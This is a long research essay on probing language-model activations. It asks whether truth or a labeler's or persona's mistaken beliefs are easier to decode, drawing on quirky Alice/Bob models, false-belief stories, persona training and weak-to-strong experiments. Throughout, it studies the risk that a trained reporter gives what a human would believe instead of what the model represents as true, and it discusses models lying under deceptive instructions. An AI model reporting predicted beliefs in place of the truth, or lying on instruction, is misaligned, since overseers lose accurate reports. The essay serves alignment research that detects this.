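A weakness of selectivity is that it depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts rather than a separate classifier, and the method learned random word tags with 74.5% accuracy. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe, but activations can also help by making words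 easy to tell apart. Hewitt and Liang saw something similar in ELMo, where a linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. It is therefore safest to compare truth and belief at the same layer.

### Information that a small probe can use

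Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a cleaner definition of what a sweep measures. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$ is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big]$$

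The **usable information** is the improvement over the best member that sees no activations:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, but with a smaller family it can be far less. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it holds as much information about its contents as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, and a network's layers can likewise create usable information about truth or belief.

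A capacity sweep estimates usable information for a series of probe families, each containing the one before, so the best achievable loss can only fall or stay level as the families grow. If the measured loss rises as the probe gets wider, the cause is overfitting or the optimizer rather than the activations.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating usable information from a sample, but the bound is loose at the sample sizes typical here. With 1,600 questions and probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, just one part of the bound is 1.2 bits at 90% confidence, which is more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no label can hold. Repeated subsamples and held-out questions are more informative in practice.

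### An answer that is an exclusive-or

As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, activations can hold a lot of information about a label but little that is usable, if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form. The simplest case takes two bits. Suppose every prompt names one of two personas, each equally often. One always answers correctly and the other always gives the opposite answer. Let $T$ be 1 if a statement is true, let $P$ be 1 if the prompt names the contrarian, and let $T$ and $P$ be independent and balanced. The persona's answer $A$ is then their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

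| Truth $T$ | Persona $P$ | Answer $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the activations store $T$ and $P$ along separate directions. A linear probe can decode truth perfectly by reading $T$. For the answer, any linear probe's score is $aT + bP$ plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The two "yes" cases score $a$ and $b$, and the two "no" cases score $0$ and $a + b$. AUROC compares each "yes" with each "no". The probe ranks $a$ above $0$ only if $a$ is positive, and ranks $b$ above $a + b$ only if $a$ is negative, so one of those comparisons succeeds and the other fails. The other two comparisons depend on the sign of $b$ in the same way. Counting ties as half, two of the four comparisons succeed whatever the weights are, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Adding random noise from the same distribution to all four cases doesn't change this.

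The failure may not show up in accuracy. A linear rule that outputs "yes" whenever $T + P$ is at least 1 gets three of the four cases right, so its accuracy is 75% even though its AUROC is still 0.5.

Two hidden units solve the problem completely:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(T - P) + \text{ReLU}(P - T)$$

A linear probe extracts 0 bits of usable information about the answer. A probe with one hidden unit extracts 0.31 bits, because it can separate one of the four cases from the other three, and a probe with two hidden units extracts the full 1 bit.

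Now suppose the activations store $A$ and $P$ instead. Since $T$ is the exclusive-or of $A$ and $P$, the algebra is the same with the names swapped, and truth becomes the expensive label. These are the best possible AUROCs in the two cases:

| Probe | Stores truth and persona: truth | Stores truth and persona: answer | Stores answer and persona: truth | Stores answer and persona: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
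| Linear | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One hidden unit | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Two hidden units | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Any two of $T$, $P$ and $A$ determine the third, so the activations hold the same two bits of information whichever pair the model stores. If it stored $T$ and $A$, linear probes could decode truth and answer equally well. Which one needs the larger probe therefore depends on which quantities the model stores, not on whether truth is simple or the persona is complicated. The stored quantities can change from layer to layer. A model that has to output the persona's answer must compute $A$ at some point, perhaps from $T$ and $P$, so sweeps over probe size at an early and a late layer could rank truth and answer in opposite orders.

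For a single labeler, $P$ can mark the questions that the labeler gets wrong, in which case $P$ is no longer balanced. If the labeler errs at random on 10% of true statements and 10% of false ones, a linear probe that reads only $T$ gets an AUROC of 0.9 for belief overall, but 0 on the disagreement set.

### Stories about mistaken characters

The false-belief stories have this structure. Noor's belief about whether the pitcher contains almond milk is correct if she saw her coworker swap the milk and wrong if she didn't. Her belief is therefore the exclusive-or of the truth and whether she missed the swap.

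Zhu and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In many heads, outside the first layers, the probe could decode what an all-knowing observer would believe. For the protagonist's belief, most heads were no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers did much better. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the best heads scored as follows:

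| Label | Best head's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All-knowing observer's belief | 97.8% | 50% |
| Protagonist's belief | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both at once, as four classes | 79.0% | 25% |

DeepSeek-7B-Chat had the same bias toward the observer, and so did both models on related tasks, such as judging what the protagonist will do next.

The best four-class probe, on a head in layer 12, gets both beliefs right 79.0% of the time, so it gets the protagonist's belief right at least that often. Oddly, the yes-or-no probe for the protagonist's belief reached only about 76.5% at best on heads outside layer 10. The difference is small, but the exclusive-or example suggests an explanation. If a head stores the truth and what Noor saw along separate directions, the four combinations sit at the corners of a square. A four-class linear probe can pick out every corner, but a yes-or-no linear probe for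 Noor's belief would have to group opposite corners, which it can't do. Part of the protagonist's belief may therefore be present as separate components that the model hasn't combined.

Zhu and colleagues' steering results fit this too. Before steering, Mistral answered 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly. Pushing its activations along the protagonist probe's direction left this almost unchanged, at 30%. Pushing them toward the case where the protagonist believes something false raised it to 66%, though accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Their own explanation is that the observer's belief masks the protagonist's, and the data don't rule this out.

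The 256-unit network that raised accuracy on Mistral has 33,281 parameters on a head with 128 outputs, compared with 129 for a linear probe. The increase is consistent with both the network combining the ingredients itself and the heads storing Noor's belief in a nonlinear form. Testing widths of one, two and four would have been more informative than going straight to 256, because two units are enough to compute an exclusive-or.

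The advantage of the observer's belief should also be given less weight, because the swap always happens in these stories. The true statement therefore always describes the outcome of the event, and a probe can decode "truth" by detecting whether the statement matches the later state of affairs. Bortoletto and colleagues probed the residual stream of 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models on the same kind of story and found accuracy near 100% for the observer's belief from the first layers onward. Accuracy reached 95% even in a model with 70 million parameters, so the label can't require much understanding of the story.

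The protagonist's belief became readable only in the middle layers, with accuracy around 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. Fine-tuning for chat raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2 7B but only slightly in Llama-2 70B. Adding an irrelevant second statement lowered accuracy for the protagonist's belief in every Llama-2 model, but accuracy for the observer's belief stayed around 95%.

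Bortoletto and colleagues also ran something close to a capacity sweep on the two label sets by training probes on the top 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 principal components. A limited number of components generally recovered most of the original accuracy, so where a linear probe could decode belief at all, it didn't need thousands of dimensions. Every probe was linear, so the sweep can't detect an exclusive-or.

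The gap between how easily truth and predicted human belief can be decoded may be narrower in larger models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on false-belief questions rises with model size in the OLMo 2 family. A model that predicts beliefs better has to compute them somewhere, though not necessarily in the activations the probe is trained on.

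### Where the model keeps a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters fill different containers with different drinks. When asked what one character believes a container holds, Llama-3-70B-Instruct first computes whether the answer is the first or second drink in the story, and only later retrieves the drink itself. To show this, they replaced the activations at the final token with those from another story. Between layers 34 and 52, the swap made the model name the original story's other drink. After layer 56, it made the model name the drink from the other story.

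A probe at the final token of layer 45 might therefore decode "the second drink" but not "coffee". A larger probe may not help, because the word could be at an earlier token. The model also does this work in response to a question. Zhu and colleagues' prompts end with a statement and contain no question about what Noor thinks, so little in them required the model to work out her verdict. Prompts that name her might make her belief much easier to decode.

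Steele and colleagues found a similar separation in stories that give an object one color in reality and another in a character's mind. The part of the activations that controls which color the model names works the same way for beliefs and reality. Swapping it changed answers about reality 89–95% as effectively as it changed answers about belief. A separate signal, at the end of the question, selects whether to report the real color or the character's. On this account, neither truth nor belief has a simpler format, since each combines a color with a selection. But the models default to the real color, which they gave 75–100% of the time when the prompt just said "The cup is".

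Their results also show that information that is easy to decode at a token may play no role in the mechanism you are studying. In layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the color word perfectly classified whether the color came from the belief clause or the reality clause, even though the part they swapped did not distinguish between the two.

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that take video as well as text, using scenes in which characters move between rooms on a grid and closed doors block their view. Linear probes on attention heads in the middle through final layers could distinguish correct from incorrect accounts of what a character believes. An account counted as incorrect if it took the wrong character's point of view or drew the wrong conclusion. The results show that the activations contain this information,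 but not how easily truth and belief can each be decoded.

### What a very large probe can work out for itself

Hewitt and Liang note that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole prompt. With Bob's addition rule, for example, an early layer might hold 37, 15 and 62 but no sum. A large enough probe could learn to add 37 and 15, raise the first digit of the sum and compare the result with 62. It would then predict Bob's belief with high accuracy from a layer where the model had not computed it.

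Hewitt and Liang found what looks like a mild case of this. Their network probe often labeled the word "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the network probe detected "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do.

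At the far right of the plot, where the probes are largest, truth and belief both become decodable, as long as the question determines the label and there are enough examples. Any remaining difference reflects noise in the labels, too little data or a poor optimizer. The comparison is useful at smaller sizes, and running the same sweep on the input embeddings or an early layer shows where it stops being useful. For example, if a probe needs two hidden units to decode belief from layer 20 but 500 to decode it from the embeddings, the layers in between have done most of the necessary computation. If two units are also enough for the embeddings, the probe may be doing all of that computation itself. The embedding probe should take the embeddings of the whole prompt as input rather than their average, because averaging discards word order and would make the model's contribution look larger than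 it is.

A sweep over probe sizes is less able to distinguish an answer that the model stores in a nonlinear form from one that the probe works out by combining simpler facts. Two hidden units would be enough in either case. Probing for the simpler facts separately can help. If linear probes can decode the truth and whether Noor saw the swap, and decoding her belief takes exactly two hidden units, we need not assume that the model also stores her belief. Changing those facts one at a time and observing the model's answer would test this more directly.

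When a probe needs two hidden units to produce an answer, the model may have stored the answer awkwardly or never computed it. This distinction doesn't matter for predicting what training will find, because a reporter has to learn those two units either way. But showing that a probe can produce the answer isn't enough to show that the model computed it.

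## What models trained to imitate a mistaken persona show

Quirky models come with both sets of labels, since Alice's answers are correct and Bob's follow a known rule. This makes them well suited to comparing how easily truth and a persona's mistakes can be decoded. So far, though, researchers have mostly used them to test whether a probe trained in contexts where the model answers truthfully still finds the truth in contexts where the model doesn't. The results reveal a good deal about where a model represents the truth while giving somebody else's answer, but less about how easily each answer can be decoded.

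### From Alice to Bob

Mallen and colleagues train a probe on prompts that name Alice, then test it on prompts that name Bob, still scoring it against the correct answers. On the disagreement set, an AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks statements by the truth, and 0 means it ranks them by Bob's beliefs. In a harder version, they train the probe only on Alice's easy questions and test it only on Bob's hard ones.

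The study compares seven linear methods. Three use one activation vector per question: logistic regression, difference in means, and linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for directions along which activations vary a lot regardless of the label. The other four use contrast pairs. The model processes each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and the probe compares the two resulting vectors. Two of these four are contrast-pair versions of logistic regression and difference in means. The other two find a direction without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two answers confident probabilities adding up to 1, and contrastive representation clustering (CRC) uses the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

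Mallen and colleagues use the *earliest informative layer*, which is the first layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on the same kind of questions it trained on. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts. Choosing the layer with the best score on Bob's questions would be cheating, because it would use the labels that the probe is supposed to supply. The rule is also designed to avoid the last layers, for reasons explained below.

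They report the results as performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is how well the model's own answers track the truth in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is how well they do so in Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between floor and ceiling, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set.

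These percentages are easy to overrate because a probe that guesses at random can recover much of the gap. Suppose that on the disagreement set the floor is an AUROC of 0.1, because the model nearly always gives Bob's answer, and the ceiling is 0.9. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, so it recovers half the gap. Recovering 75% means an AUROC of 0.70, and recovering 89% means 0.81.

Interpreting the scores therefore requires the random probes that Mallen and colleagues include as a baseline. Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, because reversing a direction that scores 0.7 gives one that scores 0.3. If the training labels determine which end of each direction counts as "true", the average can be higher, and the excess shows how much of the variation in the activations follows truth. A trained probe should be judged only by how far it exceeds this average.

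### The same test on a recurrent network

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8b. Mamba is a recurrent network, which carries a state of fixed size from token to token instead of looking back at all the earlier tokens. For comparison they used BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same text, and fine-tuned each model on 11 of the quirky datasets. These are the average AUROCs for truth on Bob's hard questions:

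| Probe trained on Alice's easy questions | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 |

(The paper's summary table has 0.52 instead of 0.71 for the transformer's contrast-pair probe. The 11 individual scores average 0.71, and the last of them, for squaring, is 0.52, so the summary figure is probably a copying error.)

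The transfer clearly isn't peculiar to transformers, but it varies widely by task. With difference in means, Mamba's scores ranged from 0.98 for the sentiment of product reviews down to 0.52 for squaring and 0.49 for modular addition. Some of the failures may reflect missing knowledge. Even when the prompt named Alice, Mamba's own answers to hard modular addition questions had an AUROC of only 0.59, so there was little for a probe to find. Missing knowledge explains the squaring failure less well, because the corresponding AUROC was 0.77.

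The averages also can't be limited to the disagreement set, because the authors dataset has a score even though its disagreement set contains only one class. The averages may therefore overstate how faithfully the probes track the truth.

Paulo and colleagues also found that probes trained in Bob's contexts could predict the answer in Alice's. I read less into this result because the truth and the model's output are the same in Alice's contexts, so a probe for whatever the model is about to answer would do as well as a probe for truth.

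### Why the middle layers do better

At the last token of the prompt, the model has to produce "True" or "False". It computes the next token's probabilities directly from the final layer's activations, so some direction in those activations must separate the two answers, whichever persona the model is imitating. In Alice's contexts, this output direction predicts the correct label as well as a truth direction does. A probe trained on those contexts can learn either direction or a mixture of the two, and in the last layers the output is likely to be the stronger signal. When the name changes to Bob, the output changes, and so does the prediction of a probe that relies on the output direction.

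In the middle layers, the model may have computed whether the statement is true but not yet what to answer. A probe trained on Alice then mostly detects truth, so it also works on Bob. This is why choosing the earliest informative layer helps. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly summarizes the quirky-model results as showing that middle-layer probes usually recover the correct answer in untruthful contexts, while later layers sometimes follow the output.

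In Bob's contexts, the late layers still encode the truth, and a linear probe can decode it about as well as in Alice's. Mallen and colleagues trained probes with truth labels in Bob's contexts, and at the final layer these reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for probes trained and tested in Alice's. Reversing Bob's answers would not be enough to produce this score, provided that the training data included questions he gets right. The probe trained in Alice's contexts goes wrong on Bob's in the late layers because it has learned the wrong direction.

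*How Context Shapes Truth*, a study of ordinary models, fits this picture. It compared the direction that separates true from false statements with and without extra context in the prompt. The two directions were most alike in the middle layers. On two datasets, including one in which the context contradicts what the model learned in training, they moved apart again in later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt seems to appear in the last layers, although this experiment did not include a persona with rules of its own.

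*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) gives weaker support than it first appears to. Its probes predicted the model's "True" or "False" output under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper suggests that deception is a late change in which token the model selects, but acknowledges that probes can't prove this. A model that obeys an instruction to lie always reverses the truth, so a probe for its output is also a probe for truth. The Bob persona is more informative because Bob is wrong only some of the time.

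### How much depends on the way the models are made

Bob has one name and one set of mistakes, and the model learned to imitate him through light fine-tuning. Each of these factors could make the results cleaner than they would be for a persona the model had picked up from ordinary text.

The name is the easiest cue to check. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built new quirky models from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. They modeled normal activations on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether Bob-like behavior on hard questions stood out, rather than decoding truth. With more names, the detectors they compared on Mistral did no better on any dataset except modular addition, and often did much worse. Some of the earlier success evidently came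 from recognizing the name.

On Mistral, one of the standard detectors, which measures how far an activation lies from the normal ones, had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both personas give the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they differ. So it mostly detected the persona, or the persona's way of working, rather than the wrong answer. The activations apparently contain a fairly strong marker for who is answering. The exclusive-or example showed that such a marker can make one label hard for a linear probe to decode when the other is easy, so any measure of decoding difficulty should take it into account.

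Johnston and colleagues also report that models often began by answering correctly for everyone, with the loss falling faster on Alice's questions, and only later learned to answer differently for Bob. Mistral never learned the quirk on the modular addition and authors tasks, and Llama never learned it on the science questions, hemispheres and authors tasks. When a model hasn't learned Bob's rule, a truth probe's transfer to his contexts doesn't show that the probe would still work if the model had learned to give his mistaken answers.

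A rank-8 update to each weight matrix leaves most of the model's original computation unchanged, and perhaps truth can still be decoded in Bob's contexts only because so small an update could not easily remove it. Mallen and colleagues also examine full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and varied prompt templates. These variations help check whether a probe depends on the light fine-tuning or on the wording of one prompt. Even full fine-tuning on a narrow rule is a modest intervention, however, and the study of historical personas described below suggests that the kind of training matters at least as much as the number of weights it can change.

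A different design, in which one model is trained on correct answers and another on wrong ones, has a serious problem that quirky models mostly avoid. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that a probe could tell the activations of two such models apart almost perfectly, but it could also separate two models fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. The result therefore showed only that fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations, and was no evidence that the dishonest model still encoded the correct answer. The quirky experiments are a much better test because a single model handles both names and the probe has to separate true from false statements within each context.

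### Three hypotheses

Mallen and colleagues set out three ways in which a model could represent knowledge while it imitates Bob.

Under **context-dependent knowledge**, the model works out the truth when the prompt names Alice, but only Bob's answer when it names Bob, so there is no reason for the truth to be available in Bob's contexts.

Under **context-independent knowledge**, the model represents the same things whichever name appears. In the full version, both answers are always in the activations, and the name only determines which one the model outputs.

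Under the **central truth** hypothesis, the model represents the truth in every context, and modifies that representation to produce Bob's answer when the prompt requires it to imitate him.

The strong version of context-dependent knowledge looks wrong for these models, since final-layer probes find the truth almost equally well under both names. The other two accounts are much harder to separate, because truth should be easy to read everywhere under both. Johnston and colleagues observed that the models learned correct answers first and Bob's exceptions later, as you would expect if the model adjusts a central truth. This is weak evidence, though, because the models knew many of the correct answers before fine-tuning and Bob's own labels are often correct, so loss would drop early on almost any account.

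*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that whether a model has a central representation of truth depends on its training data. In a synthetic experiment, the researchers trained models on the answers of four artificial agents to problems with made-up operators, then probed for truth on operators that the probe had not seen. The probes did better when the data allowed some agents to be grouped together as truthful. Without such a group, results varied more. On this view, a truth direction that holds across contexts summarizes which sources tend to be reliable, and learning one is useful to a model only when reliable sources agree in its training data.

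Interventions could help decide between the hypotheses. Mallen and colleagues push the activations toward "true" or "false" along their probes' directions $w$ and see whether the model's answer changes. If the model derives Bob's answers from a central representation of truth, a push in the middle layers should change its answers for both Bob and Alice. If it already represents both answers side by side, a push along the truth direction should change Alice's answer and have little effect on Bob's. Late layers are unsuitable for this test because a direction that partly reflects the output will change the output under any hypothesis.

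The position of the name in the prompt also matters. The arithmetic prompts put the name at the end, and a token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so everything the model computes on the sum itself is identical for Alice and Bob. Some knowledge in these prompts has to be independent of the name because of the word order. The capitals prompts put the name near the start, so the model is free to compute only what Bob needs. A test of the hypotheses should therefore analyze the two kinds of prompt separately, and the capitals prompts are more informative.

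### Two labels, two contexts

All the scores so far measure whether a probe ranks statements correctly, often after moving it from one context to another, but not how hard each label is to decode. A truth probe trained on Alice might transfer perfectly to Bob after 800 examples, while a probe for Bob's answers needs only 50 in the same contexts. Perfect transfer would show that the truth direction is stable, but not which label is easier to decode. Transfer can also fail even when truth is very easy to decode in each context separately, if it lies along a different direction in each.

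To measure cost, you would train a new probe for each label in each context, using the same questions, and compare the codelengths. There are four combinations:

| Label | Prompt names Alice | Prompt names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Published: final-layer AUROC of 0.867. A short code fits all three hypotheses. | Published: final-layer AUROC of 0.862. A long code would favor context-dependent knowledge, and a short one the other two. |
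| Bob's answer | No published score. A short code would favor context-independent knowledge, and a long one the other two. | Partly published, in transfer tests that train probes in Bob's contexts. A short code in late layers fits all three. |

None of the four has a published codelength. Mallen and colleagues report no learning curves or capacity sweeps, and neither do Paulo and colleagues or Johnston and colleagues in their follow-ups. Nobody else appears to have published any of these measurements for quirky models.

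The closest results cover only part of the problem. Mallen and Belrose plotted accuracy against labeling budgets, but for whole models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks that don't involve Bob. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) has learning curves for truth probes, with up to a million labels. It also fits curves to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using at most 10,000 labels each, and predicts that one type of probe on the 7-billion-parameter model would need 14,900 labels to bring its error down to 0.13. This is a useful warning that the last reductions in a truth probe's error can take many labels. But these are ordinary models, and without a second curve for someone's mistaken beliefs, the results can't show whether truth or those beliefs can be decoded with fewer labels.

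The most important cell in the table is the empty one, which would show how many bits per label it takes to decode Bob's answer when the prompt names Alice. Suppose that the labels are balanced, that truth takes 0.3 bits per label under either name, and that Bob's answer takes 0.4 bits when the prompt names him. If Bob's answer also takes 0.4 bits when the prompt names Alice, the model computes it whichever name the prompt uses. If it takes 0.9 bits, the model probably computes it only when the prompt names Bob.

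This matters for the human simulator because a reporter reads the activations of a model that is doing some other job, and the prompt may never mention the person who labeled the reporter's training data. Researchers therefore need to measure how hard it is to decode the labeler's belief when nothing has called for it, which is much closer to decoding Bob's answers under Alice's name than under his own. If a researcher measured both labels only in Bob's contexts, where the model has to output his answer, belief could look far easier to decode than it would be for a real reporter.

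When the empty cell has a long code, measuring code length at every layer can separate the two remaining hypotheses. If the model represents the truth centrally and perturbs it to get Bob's answer, then in Bob's contexts the truth should get a short code first and his answer should get one a few layers later. If the model's knowledge depends on context, his answer could get a short code without the truth having one at any layer.

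A short code in the empty cell must be compared with the code length before fine-tuning, since many of Bob's rules can be decoded with a short code from any model. Class balance can also differ extremely between easy and hard questions. In Johnston and colleagues' version of the science dataset, over 99% of the correct labels are "true" among the easy examples and over 99% are "false" among the hard ones, so there is almost nothing to encode in either group.

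None of this requires designing new models, and Paulo and colleagues were able to reuse the datasets and the code. A few thousand small probes are still needed.

### Personas that the model already knows

Bob exists only in the fine-tuning data. A language model would learn about human labelers more the way it learns about Charles Darwin, from a great deal of text that includes what he got wrong. In their June 2026 study of role-playing, Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that speaks as someone like Darwin also comes to represent that person's errors as true.

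The experiments used 15 personas, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were historical figures and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The truth probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false plain statements. Its output was rescaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The experiments then measured how far the probe's scores for the persona's false beliefs moved toward 1 after different kinds of training.

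After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model took on the persona's identity in 98.4% of its answers to questions about who it was, but the measure of its false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When the researchers presented one of these false claims as the model's own and then objected that many experts disagree, the model defended it 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for statements that were both true and believed at the time.

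Two more intensive training methods had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs 62% of the time. The other method fine-tunes a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as giving bad medical advice, which makes it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. This method had the largest effect on the truth probe, whose score rose by 0.28 on falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

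The headline figure for character training, 0.124, isn't directly comparable with that 0.28. It matches the gap that Sturgeon and colleagues report at layer 30 between falsehoods the persona would believe and those it would reject. At layer 56, where they measured the effect of emergent misalignment, the gap is 0.201. With that figure, character training still falls in between, but closer to emergent misalignment than it does with 0.124.

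Heavier training also rotated the truth direction. Its cosine similarity between the original and trained models averaged 0.82 for ordinary persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. For quirky models, this suggests that light fine-tuning leaves the truth direction mostly in place, so a probe trained elsewhere still works, which seems to support the central truth hypothesis. Deeper persona training may change what a model treats as true, in which case decoding difficulty measured on Bob would be a poor guide.

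One of their side experiments comes closer than any quirky-model result to measuring how easily a persona's beliefs can be decoded. They trained a linear probe to separate falsehoods the persona would believe from those it would reject. Because every statement was false, the probe couldn't use truth to tell them apart. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, so what a persona would endorse appears to be separate from what the model represents as true.

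This result may not show that a person's beliefs lie along a clean direction of their own, which would help a human simulator, because the two kinds of falsehood differ in more than endorsement. The instructions for generating them specified superseded theories and genuine misconceptions for one kind, and for the other a mix that included invented historical events and claims already debunked at the time. The probe could be detecting how familiar a claim is rather than whether Darwin would endorse it, since a theory such as the luminiferous aether appears in thousands of books and an invented event appears in none.

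Sturgeon and colleagues raise a similar worry about their truth probe, which may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also trained the probe on plain text but applied it to chat-formatted text. It still worked well at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Several of their analyses use layer 30, including the one that produced the 0.124, so those deserve less weight than the results from layer 56.

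A stricter test of the persona's beliefs would give the same statement opposite labels for two people. Darwin, in 1882, would have accepted that the aether transmits light waves, and Alan Turing would not. To output "yes" for Darwin and "no" for Turing, a probe can't rely on how familiar the claim is and has to use information that depends on the person. Comparing the number of bits it needs for this with the number it needs for truth on the same statements would fairly test which is easier to decode.

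## Whether a learner picks up the cheaper answer

Probes on frozen activations can show that one answer is easier to decode, but not that a model trained on a labeler's answers will learn to give it. Training loss is lower for whichever answer better matches the labels, including their mistakes, and this can outweigh any tendency to learn the easier answer. To measure the effect of ease of decoding, experimenters have to vary how predictable the mistakes are while keeping the labels equally accurate, or train on examples that fit both answers equally well.

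### Supervisors that are easy to imitate

In weak-to-strong training, a large model, the student, learns from the labels of a smaller model, its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. The student's score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of that gap it closes, so a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. Although training rewards perfect imitation, students almost always beat their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, but students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

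In an appendix to the study, Burns and colleagues tested whether this success depends on how hard the supervisor's errors are to imitate. They took activations from a mid-sized model on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor was a linear probe that read only the first $k$ numbers in the activation vector. It was trained on the correct answers to 10,000 questions, then labeled another 13,000. The student was a linear probe that read the whole vector, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by setting its weights on the remaining numbers to zero.

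These students barely improved on their supervisors, and agreed with them more often than the supervisors were right. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement had to come from shared mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students were trained on limited data with a light penalty on large weights.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors'. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random errors tend to average out. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 inputs. The student got close to that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones.

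This is what you would expect if learners adopt answers that are easy to fit, but the linear experiment can't show whether the student adopted the supervisor's labels because they were easy to fit or because it was trained to match them. A follow-up with full fine-tuning is more informative because it kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed only which questions had them. Different versions put the wrong labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, random questions, or those where a model trained on correct labels was most or least confident. PGR varied enormously between these versions. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a weak model's errors, while with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

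In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's weak label to every question, in wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could imitate its supervisor by copying one word. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that included a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels.

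| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The 0.046 comes with a spread of ±0.108, so the confidence loss helped on several tasks but did not reliably help overall.

This is close to the worst case for a language model, in which the residual stream already contains a forecast of the labeler's answer and the human simulator only has to look it up. But it exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the prompt contained the supervisor's actual answer. A model's forecast would sometimes be wrong, and each wrong forecast slightly reduces the reward for imitation.

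### Why larger students copied less

On the original tasks, larger students reproduced their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger students had more capacity to fit the mistakes and were trained without early stopping. They suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit when fine-tuning data is limited. Alternatively, larger models may represent the correct answer more clearly and so give it more often.

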